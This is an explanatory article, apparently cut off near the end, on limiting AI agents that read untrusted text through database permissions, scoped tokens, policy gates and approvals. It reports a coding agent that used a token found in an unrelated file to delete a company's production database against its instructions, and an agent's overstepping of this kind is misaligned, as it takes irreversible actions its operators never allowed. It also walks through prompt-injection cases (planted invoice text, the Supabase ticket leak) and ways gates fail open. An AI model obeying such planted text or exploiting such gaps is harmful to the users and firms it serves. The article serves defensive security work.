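# Permission checks, cryptographic signatures and second approvals as controls on AI agents that read untrusted text

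## Why can an agent's instructions not serve as its permissions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, a database or a payment service, that it can use on someone's behalf. Businesses use agents to sort mail, answer support tickets, write software and pay bills. People use the term loosely. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, applies it to anything from a chat assistant that can run code to large systems in which agents hand work to one another.

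The company that operates an agent writes standing instructions for it, and the user adds a task. Either may include limits, such as paying only suppliers on a list or asking before deleting anything. These limits hold only if the model follows them. In computer security, a permission is a rule that a mechanism outside a program enforces on it, however badly the program behaves. Instructions are easy to mistake for permissions because the results are the same when the model behaves well and the text it reads is friendly. The results can differ when the agent reads untrusted input, meaning text that someone other than its user or operator may have written.

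### One stream of text

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the simple loop that most agents run. A system message sets the agent's role and lists its tools, and the user's task follows. The model then writes out some reasoning and a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with stated arguments, such as sending an email with a given recipient and body. The model only produces the text of this request. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the extended conversation and proposes the next call. The loop ends when the agent finishes the task or meets some other stopping condition.

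The problem arises because, before each step, software joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Only short markers show which parts came from the system, the user or a tool. Hofer and colleagues point out that the model processes a sentence from a retrieved email through the same mechanisms as a sentence from the user.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless application passes them to the database as part of a query. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the form's contents, so that the database engine can never run the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may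 never have an equivalent defence, because a model does not separate instructions from data as a database does and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark the untrusted parts, train the model to favour the user's instructions or scan for attacks. David C grants that some of these techniques make attacks harder, but they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself does not make.

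### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose a firm's agent reads supplier email and pays invoices, and a user asks it to pay this month's bills. One invoice contains a new account number and a claim that the finance director has already agreed to the change. If the agent pays the new account, a stranger has directed the firm's money. This is prompt injection, a term dating from 2022 for text in an agent's input that gets it to act for the text's author instead of its user. Security writers call this version indirect because the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it instead of talking to the agent.

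The invoice does not have to look like an attack, because suppliers do change banks and finance directors do approve the change. A stricter instruction, such as "accept new details only with the director's approval", does not help much, because the invoice already contains a claim that the director approved. The model receives both real approval and a stranger's claim of approval as text.

Fraudsters already put instructions for AI agents in phishing emails. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails posed as messages from the target's founders or chief executive, carried false invoices for around $88,000 and typically went to financial controllers. They also contained an instruction for email agents, hidden from human readers. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*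 (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has also found phishing emails that target both people and AI assistants.

An email of this kind does not prove that any agent obeyed it, but laboratory evidence on obedience is easier to find. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine bypassed the user's policies and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). If an agent can lift its spending cap, the cap works only as a reminder.

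### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on other people's behalf long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted its compiler, a program that translates users' code, to record statistics in a file in the system directory, so staff gave the compiler permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and opened the file. The compiler then wrote debugging output over the billing records.

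Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The output routine had been correct until the compiler received its licence. The compiler then had authority from both its licence and the user who ran it, but no way to specify which it was using for which file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have fixed the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

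An agent fits the story of the confused deputy rather well, because it holds its user's credentials (tokens, keys or passwords that a service accepts as authority to act) and takes direction from text that anyone may have written. An agent that only summarises mail can do little damage, like the compiler before it had its licence. If the agent is connected to a payment tool, the same model can move money with no change to its code. The one difference David C sees is that an agent is harder to repair. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it keep its two authorities apart, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so they can only limit what it can do when confused.

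### The reference monitor

The classic design for such a limit is the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) set out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its panel had to plan for an authorised user with bad intentions. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of authorised kinds of access. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write" where they meet.

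The monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson's report applied these conditions to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while it was working for the user. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to verify.

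An instruction in a prompt is a weaker control than GCOS III. No mechanism compares each tool call with it. Anyone whose text reaches the model can tamper with the instruction, without special access, by adding a contrary one to the same stream. Verifying it would require verifying the model's behaviour on every text it might read. In a test reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), three models told to seek approval still permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations, and the paper calls a prompt "a request, not an enforcement mechanism". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs, and keeping the monitor outside it.

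The monitor still needs a sensible list, and the usual guides for writing one are the protection principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) lists these principles and the reference monitor among the roots of current agent defences. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Separation of privilege means that a lock is safer if it needs two keys held by different people, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, because no single mistake or breach of trust can open it.

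Applying least privilege to an agent often means leaving out a tool. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email agent that receives a stranger's message containing instructions to collect private mail and forward it. The theft works only if the same agent can read untrusted content, access private data and communicate externally, so removing any one of these abilities stops it. This also limits what the agent can do, and operators have often left agents with more privilege than they need. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks, and excess privilege played a part in at least six. In one, a coding agent required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses but exempted one such command, which the attacker used to send secrets from the developer's machine.

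### Lowering the odds and limiting the damage

Model developers can fairly reply that models are getting much better at ignoring planted text. Anthropic reports that, in tests of agent safety, its July 2026 model Claude Opus 5 improved most in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan they succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Operators have good reason to use this protection.

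How often attacks succeed, though, depends on the setting and on how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt (57.1% with safeguards). If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n, which for p = 0.178 passes 85% at the tenth. The measured rate rose more slowly, probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attempt while others fail early. Defences that look perfect against a fixed set of attacks have also done badly against attackers who adapt. Aljumaily and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others that bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them with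 success rates above 90%, although most had reported rates near zero.

It helps to split a successful attack into its two steps:

P(attack succeeds) = P(model proposes the attacker's call) × P(call goes through, given that the model proposes it)

A model-based defence makes an agent less likely to obey harmful instructions in the text it reads. A deterministic check limits what the agent can do if it obeys them. The check is a rule run by ordinary code, which gives the same answer for the same action and state whatever text the model has read, so the limit holds even if the model obeys every time.

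Aljumaily and colleagues tested two small open models over 156 attack episodes each. The smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger in 84%. A monitor that tied the agent's powers to the user's task cut successful attacks to 1.3% and 7.7%, stopping all but about one in fifty of the smaller model's bad proposals and one in eleven of the larger model's. For the larger model, marking the untrusted text and adding a detector worked better than this deterministic monitor, reducing obedience to the attacker to 0%. However, the attacks were static, and that defence relies on keeping the model from obeying the text, which an attacker can try to overcome by rewriting it. To beat the monitor, an attacker has to find a harmful call that the rules allow, and a defender can read the rules to look for such calls in advance.

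### Three families of control

Permission checks are rules in a database, an account or a policy gate (the program between the agent and its tools that allows, denies or escalates each tool call). They block anything outside a fixed limit. Signatures are values computed with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use them to check who signed a message and whether it has changed since. Approvals hold an action until someone other than the agent agrees to it.

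Code can block a payment until someone approves it, but the approval comes from a person or another model, and either can make mistakes or be deceived. Aljumaily and colleagues class every defence that includes human approval as non-deterministic for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum worries that some confirmation prompts create only an illusion of oversight, because users may click through them without reading.

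### How tests keep score

Tests of all these controls often report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Task utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Neither means much without the other, since an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate tasks.

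*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark for measuring both. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated workplaces with working tools, covering office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Each environment also has several attacker goals. In banking, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill while an attacker plants text to make it send the attacker money. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases (40 × 6 for office work, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking). The benchmark measures utility without attacks, utility under attack (the agent completes the task with no adversarial side effects) and attack success rate. Code determines each result by inspecting what changed in the simulated accounts, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting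 as judge.

Hofer and colleagues describe a version of the AgentDojo benchmark with more than 900 combinations, so scores from two papers that use it may not cover the same cases. An attack success rate also counts a misleading email and an emptied bank account as one success each. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore added a harm score from 0 to 10. They simulated a model that obeys every injection, so defences inside the prompt necessarily failed completely. With their task-bound monitor, attacks still succeeded in 23.1% of episodes, but the average harm was 0.69 and no severe actions got through. The remaining harm was in-policy, meaning that it came from actions that every rule in force permits, such as sending an allowed recipient an email with a phishing link in the body.

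## How do database and account permissions limit an agent?

A database is one of the few places where something like Anderson's reference monitor usually checks an agent's actions. For each query, the database engine checks whether the account that opened the connection may read or change the tables in the query. No text in an email can alter this check. But the engine checks only the account's permissions, so the protection depends on whose account the agent uses and how much that account may do.

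### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent commonly gets its permissions in one of three ways. It can have a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. It can use the user's own account, with all of the user's permissions. Or the user can delegate some of their permissions to it, such as permission to read one calendar for an hour.

A shared service account is convenient because one credential works for every user. But the account needs enough privilege for the user who requires the most, so it has permissions that other users lack, as Tymshare's compiler did. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who is not allowed to see salaries but uses an agent that is. If the employee asks an ordinary question about salaries, the personnel database checks the agent's account and returns them, which makes the agent a confused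 deputy. The safe rule is to allow an action only if the user and the agent both have permission for it, but a database cannot apply this rule if the service account is the only identity it receives.

In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 254 public programs that connect agents to SQL databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for finding and calling tools. For 81.5% of these MCP servers, the setup instructions specified more authority than the operations in the code required. The instructions for 47 servers specified complete control of the database, although 31 of those servers only read and inserted rows. The 81.5% figure may be somewhat high, because the comparison left out queries that a server receives only at run time, and some servers are meant to run whatever SQL the model writes.

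In the paper's demonstration, planted text led a reporting tool to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The audit log showed an ordinary administrative command from a valid account. Ma and colleagues then added a check in the host's operating system that identifies which process sent a query and blocks operations above the level allowed for that process. The check stopped the deletion and added 28 microseconds to the average query. It distinguishes only between reading data, changing data and administration, so it cannot separate one customer's orders from another's. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a separate account with minimal privileges for each server remains a strong baseline.

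Giving the agent the user's account solves the salary problem, since the agent can then see only what the user can see. But text written by a stranger could then get the agent to do anything the user can do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this arrangement impersonation, because outside services cannot tell the agent from the user and their logs attribute the agent's actions to the user.

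Delegation usually relies on OAuth, the standard that lets one app use a person's account at another service without learning the password. The person approves a list of scopes, such as reading files, and the app receives an access token that the service accepts until it expires. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that under unmodified OAuth, an agent must either replay the user's token or hold broad, permanent keys. Token exchange avoids both by having the agent present its own credential together with the user's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token that names the user and the agent separately. The service can then check and record each of them.

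Even when a token has two names on it, it limits an agent only as much as its scopes do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task. People also often give an assistant too much access or too little, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found in a study with 205 participants. This is partly because nobody may know which data an agent needs until it is partway through the task.

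### One customer's orders

Narrow permissions are easier to write for a fixed job. Suppose a shop's support agent answers tickets from customers who have logged in, and it may read only the orders of the customer it is helping. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, an administrator would start by creating an account, which PostgreSQL calls a role, and granting it one privilege:

```sql
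CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO support_agent;
```

A database role granted only SELECT (the SQL command for reading) on the orders table cannot read the payments or staff tables, and it cannot change or delete an order. It can still read every customer's orders, so instructions in a ticket might lead the agent to look up a neighbour's.

Row-level security, a database rule that limits which rows of a table an account can read or change, closes this gap:

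```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

The expression after USING works as an extra condition on every read. Before the agent starts, the shop's application sets "app.customer_id" to, say, 4182. If the model then queries all orders, the database returns only customer 4182's, and a query for customer 4183's orders returns no rows. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that tables have no such policies by default, so a grant gives access to every row until an administrator turns the feature on. Once it is on, a role without a matching policy gets no rows.

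The shop could instead tell the model which rows it may use and trust it to comply when it writes queries. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested this approach on 298 combinations of a question and a role. The violation rate was 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.3% for DeepSeek-Coder, an open model. Newer models would probably do better. But even 2.8% would be too high for a shop with a thousand tickets a day, and a correctly configured database makes no such errors.

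### Two ways to misconfigure the rule

PostgreSQL exempts some roles from row-level rules. Superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass them. A table's owner normally does too, unless the owner turns on the FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY setting. This is easy to miss because developers often connect their software with the account that created the tables. A tester who logs in with an ordinary account will see the rule working, while the agent, connected as the owner, can read every row.

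The example above contains the other mistake, because "app.customer_id" is an ordinary session setting that anyone who can send SQL over the connection can change. An agent that writes its own SQL could therefore switch to another customer, and the database would apply the rule for that customer instead. The customer's identity has to come from somewhere the agent's SQL cannot change. The application might give each conversation its own database login and record which customer that login serves in a table that the agent can read but not write. The policy would then look up the customer by login. Alternatively, the agent might send no SQL and only pick from a few queries that the application runs for it.

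*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which specifies gateways between agents and applications, requires the server to establish the boundary between customers itself and never rely on an identifier that the caller supplies. For the shop, this means that the customer number must come from the login on its website, not from the text of a ticket.

### Procedures for changing data

The support agent will eventually need to change data, for example to cancel an order. Permission to update the orders table could let it alter prices, or mark an order as cancelled without recording a refund. A stored procedure, which is a small program kept in the database, is safer because an administrator can let a role run it without giving that role any right to change the underlying tables. A procedure for cancellations could take an order number, check that the order belongs to the current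 customer and has not shipped, mark it as cancelled and record the refund. The database would make both changes or neither, so the agent could not cancel an order without recording the refund.

Such procedures often run with their owner's privileges. PostgreSQL calls them security-definer functions, and Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies* notes that they can reach data the caller cannot. If the owner is exempt from row-level rules, the procedure is too, so its own code has to check the customer.

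Fixed menus also make an agent less useful. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that developers would have to predict all the data future tasks will need. Developers can probably do this for a support desk with a dozen routine requests, but they cannot do it for an analyst who asks a new question every hour. The analyst would do better with a read-only account and row-level rules.

### The Supabase demonstration

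Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, publishes an MCP server that lets coding agents query them. In 2025 a team called General Analysis showed how such an agent could leak a database even with row-level security switched on. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the team's description of the attack. A developer asks Cursor, an AI coding tool, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor's agent connects with the "service_role" role, which is exempt from all row-level rules. One ticket contains an attacker's instructions. Following them, the agent copies a private table of access tokens into the ticket's messages, where the attacker can read it.

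Listing tickets doesn't require access to the private table or permission to write messages. With a role that could only read tickets, the agent would have failed at both steps, even if the text had still fooled the model.

Supabase's response, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), disputes part of this account. It says that row-level security remained "fully enforced", that the MCP server was operating with higher privilege, and that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. These claims may all be true, but row-level security does not limit an agent that is exempt from it.

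Supabase had already tried to make the model more careful by wrapping query results in warnings and experimenting with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It acknowledges that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It also offers a read-only mode, which Willison notes stops an attacker from getting the data back through the database. Supabase still ranks prompt injection as the main concern in that mode, because an agent that can read private data may reveal it some other way. Its firmest advice is never to connect agents directly to production data, the live records of a business. A programmer can work on a copy with invented customers instead, but a support agent has to read real orders, so it needs the narrow role.

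### Scope, expiry and storage of credentials

Outside databases, permissions usually belong to an access token or key. A well-designed token or key allows only particular operations on particular resources and expires soon. Surapani and colleagues describe just-in-time credentials, which a system issues only when a specific call needs them and only after checking the user, the policy and the call. The agent keeps a separate credential that identifies it but gives it no authority to act.

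Database and account permissions limit an agent only if the service enforces them. Some services don't offer narrow credentials. Datta (2026) warns in *Railway's security incident* that anyone with a connection string for a Prisma Postgres database can read and write all of it, because Prisma cannot restrict the credential to certain tables or make it read-only. Other services accept a credential in systems it wasn't meant for. In October 2026, an outside attacker stole a credential that Railway, a cloud hosting company, had meant only for building customers' software, but another internal system also accepted it. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident Report* that no more than 1.85% of customer workspaces eventually lost stored secrets.

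Operators can also keep the credential away from the model by having a tool server or gateway hold it and add it to each request. The agent can then use the tool but cannot copy the credential or use it elsewhere. This fails if the agent can read the server's files, as a coding agent on a developer's laptop often can. Ma and colleagues found working passwords or complete connection strings in the published code of 18.1% of the MCP servers they studied. Browser login with short-lived tokens at least avoids leaving permanent keys in configuration files.

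### The PocketOS deletion

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

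The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers test changes. It found a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted every other operation in Railway's programming interface (API), including deletion. A single call took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the backups stored with it.

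The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The agent had been instructed not to take destructive actions that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the instructions did not stop the call.

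Railway employee Abdelwahab gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so the API ran it as it would any deployment script's request. A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. People could make the same mistake without an agent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer describes deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent.

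PocketOS recovered its data, as Crane announced on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters whether or not customers arrange their own, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made these backups look unavailable. Railway now applies the same 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delays the deletion of backups. These delays protect volumes, but not data that someone removes with an SQL command inside the database. A customer who did that, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and learned that the same safeguards did not apply.

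Crane complained that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that customers could already create tokens for a single workspace or project, but accepted that Railway had not made the right choice obvious. Both have a point, because the narrower tokens limit where they work but not what they can do there. Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens as limited to one environment, such as staging, while the *Railway User Guide* from Scytale, a compliance company, notes that Railway's tokens have no permission scopes. A token for staging would have saved the production database. But Crane presumably needed to manage the live service's domains, and a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete its volume. The job called for a token that could only change domains. An expiry date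 would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it.

The PocketOS deletion shows how much damage a call can do when a token permits it and only an instruction forbids it. The agent made the call by mistake, without an attack or planted text, so the case doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause such a deletion. One incident also can't show how often agents make this mistake unprompted. The token would have worked equally well for an agent under an attacker's direction. In either case, a narrower token would have blocked the call, and a delayed deletion would have limited the damage, though an attacker, unlike a mistaken agent, might then look for another harmful call that the token allowed.

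### Permitted actions that the user did not want

Suppose the shop has done all of this. Its support agent can read one customer's orders and cancel them through the procedure, and it cannot access any other credential. The customer asks when a parcel will arrive and pastes in a message supposedly from the courier. The message contains an instruction to cancel the order, and the agent follows it. The database has no record of what the customer asked for, and every check passes because the order belongs to the right customer and has not shipped.

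*Bounded Agents* (2026) considers a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email. Each call is permissible on its own, but the token has no rule against combining them to send confidential data to an outsider. Whether a particular email serves the user depends on the task, the recipient and what the agent has just read. The account's permissions include none of this information, though a program that inspects each call could take some of it into account.

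## How does a program check each action before it runs?

A policy gate receives each tool call, with its arguments, before the tool runs, and compares it with the operator's rules and with whatever the operator records about the task. Unlike a database's permissions, the gate can therefore take the customer's request into account. For example, the shop's gate could hold every cancellation until the customer confirms it on the website.

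### From proposed call to verdict

The gate first has to intercept the call. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes four places to do this: a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own program, a gateway in front of an MCP server, a proxy on the agent's network connection, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. A gate cannot check calls that bypass it, so an operator who puts one in front of an MCP server still has to cover any built-in tools the agent has. The rules must also be out of the agent's reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps the rules and keys on a separate system that the agent has no credentials for.

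The gate then puts the arguments into a standard form and looks up the rules for the tool. Shaw's own system, Oathpost, has rules about who is calling, which tools that caller may use, the argument values, the destination, the number of recent calls and the person the agent acts for.

Finally, the gate allows the call, denies it or escalates it, holding it until a person decides. After a denial, the agent usually receives the reason in place of the tool's result and can look for another way to do the task. In Shaw's tests on one laptop, the median decision took between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds, depending on where the gate was placed.

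### A policy for sending email

Suppose the shop's support agent also has a tool for sending email. A small policy for it might look like this:

```yaml
tool: send_email
rules:                      # the first rule that matches decides
  - deny:     attachments > 0
  - deny:     sent_this_hour >= 20
  - allow:    recipients == [customer_on_ticket]
  - escalate: every recipient is in staff_directory
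no_match: deny
on_error: deny
```

The gate takes "customer_on_ticket" from the customer's login, so the text of a ticket cannot change it. It merges the To, Cc and Bcc addresses into one list, "recipients". If planted text gets the agent to copy in a stranger, the list no longer equals the customer's address, no rule matches, and the gate denies the call. A person must approve email to staff, because a colleague might act on it.

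The hourly limit caps the damage from harmful emails that the other rules allow. *aiAuthZ* has a similar limit but does not count denied calls, so an attacker cannot use them to exhaust the allowance.

This policy does not check the body of the email. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested the same gap with a coding agent that uploads status reports to an approved service. Planted text got the agent to add a secret to the upload, and a rule that checked only the destination allowed the upload. They then added a filter that searched uploads for lines from the secret file. It worked in a pilot, but in a larger test it missed a secret that the agent had copied without the rest of its line. The shop's risk is smaller because its agent can read only the data of the customer it is writing to.

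### Why the tool's name is not enough

The simplest gate is a list of permitted tools, but like a scope such as "email.send", it does not restrict the arguments of a call. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which generates tests for gates, therefore uses only permitted tools in its violating calls. One such call makes a transfer above the policy's limit.

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) found that a rule based on the tool's name stopped 31 of 285 unauthorised calls. Further checks on where an argument's value came from, the stage of the task and the number of earlier uses stopped all but five of the rest, and refused none of 227 legitimate calls. The researchers constructed many of the unauthorised calls to test these further checks, so the figures don't measure how common each kind is in real attacks.

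Some rules also depend on the current state of the records. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, worked with a simulated airline whose cancellation tool cancels any booking that exists, even if the airline's policy forbids it. Their gate looks up the fare, the timing, the insurance and any flights already taken before it allows the call.

### One form for each argument

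A rule that compares an argument with a stored value works only if both are in the same form. An email address may include capitals or a display name. A file can be reached by a full path, a path relative to the current folder, a short name or a link from elsewhere on the disk. If a rule lists only one of these, a call that uses another may get past it. The gate should therefore work out which file a path leads to, or where a web address leads, before it looks up the rule.

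Shell commands are the hardest to standardise because a single line can start several programs, assemble a file name from pieces or run a script that opens files itself. The gate would have to determine what the command will do. It is safer to use a structured request wherever one is enough, with an operation from a fixed list, a full path and typed arguments.

Comparing messages exactly can also block harmless actions. Singh and Srinivasa tested a rule that permitted only a few exact messages. It blocked both attacks but also both harmless uploads, because the agent had written the line break differently. Once the rule converted line breaks to one form, both harmless uploads went through and both attacks still failed. The second test had only four runs, but it suggests that the rule had blocked harmless uploads because of how the text was represented, not because it checked the content.

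### When the check itself fails

A gate can crash, lose its connection to the policy or receive an argument it cannot process. Engineers say that it fails closed if it then refuses the call, and fails open if it lets the call through.

Shaw sent 1,360 generated calls through Oathpost's four interception points. The policy limited a search tool to 100 results, and three of the points correctly denied a call that asked for vastly more. The fourth, the hook for coding agents, could not convert the oversized number, so it never checked the call against the policy. It refused the call in sessions set to fail closed, but in sessions set to fail open, which is Oathpost's default, it did not stop the call and only raised a counter of missing records. Planted text can influence the arguments an agent chooses, so an attacker could use an error like this to get past a correct policy.

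Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open, so that bugs in their gates would not block legitimate bookings. This is reasonable for guarding against an agent's mistakes, but much less so when an attacker may be trying to make the gate fail. Making a gate fail closed also takes work. In the separation-of-duties study cited earlier, Jing broke parts of a gate in 32 test cases, for instance by removing its policy file. The gate failed closed in 87.5% of them.

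### The 313-case benchmark

Those 32 cases come from a 313-case benchmark that tests the policy gate as part of a larger system. In that system, a planner drafts actions, the gate decides whether to allow each one, an executor runs only the actions the gate has allowed, and an auditor later reviews the log. The other cases are 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations disguised to get past the rules, and 31 attempts to misuse an approval.

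Jing compared eight variants of the system. The main results cover six, leaving out an old control and a variant with an intermediate mix of features. Attack success is the share of the 117 runnable disguised operations that got through.

| Variant | Attack success | Ordinary tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% (115 of 117) | 0% |
| Rules on the text of commands | 43.6% (51 of 117) | 0% |
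| Structured requests only | 22.2% (4 of 18) | 0% |
| Full four-role system | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0% |
| Full system, with a file check before execution | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% (9 of 117) | 11.1% (6 of 54) |

The variant for structured requests could receive only 18 of the attacks, so its rate cannot be compared with the others. The file check made no difference here because it targets files that change after approval, but it raised the share of approval attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

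The sandbox, an operating system restriction on which files a running program can change, stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past the other controls. Because the operating system enforces it, the restriction applies to the file a command reaches, however the command is written. Without the sandbox, a gate for shell commands would have failed to stop nearly a third of the attacks tested.

The sandbox also caused all six task denials. The gate's rules allowed work in a temporary folder where the sandbox blocked writing, so some tasks passed the gate and then failed. Making the gate's and sandbox's rules match should allow at least some of these tasks to succeed.

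The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, in a copy of the system. Five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect. That is 7.6%, close to the modelled rate, but none of the five was among the successes the model had predicted. One command deleted a file outside the agent's workspace, because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the disk volume that held the workspace. The overall rate is therefore better supported than any claim about which attacks the sandbox stops.

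### Models told to seek approval

For comparison, Jing gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash and GPT-6 Astra a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and had each model judge 150 of the cases five times. In 447 readable decisions on dangerous operations, the models permitted the operation 349 times (78.1%). They permitted 94.7% of the disguised dangerous operations. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, each model gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

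The 78.1% probably overstates how often the models ignored the instruction. Jing counts a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on dangerous operations, although it asked for approval in 32.7% of its calls across the whole sample. But the same rule applies to the gate, so it does not explain the gap between the models and the gate. However, the models stopped at most one in 30 ordinary tasks, fewer than the sandboxed system did.

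### Four defects

Running the benchmark also exposed four defects in Jing's system, none of which the design review had caught:

- An undefined variable made the gate deny every request of two kinds. This looked like strictness, so the overall scores did not reveal it.
- The log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once, from 9.66% with two writers to 31.32% with eight.
- An approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run. In an end-to-end test, two of seven attempts to exploit this deleted a decoy file.
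- The executor accepted an approval more than once.

Jing fixed the last two defects by making each approval valid for only one use and only for the exact content approved. The first defect also shows that failing closed can make a broken feature look safe.

### Progent's rules for each task

Jing's policy file has 17 fixed rules, but an office assistant may get a different task every few minutes. Fixed rules broad enough for all of these tasks would also permit many attacks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives each task its own policy.

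A Progent rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the matching calls. Forbid rules take priority, and the gate blocks any call that matches no rule:

call allowed ⇔ no forbid rule matches it, and at least one allow rule does

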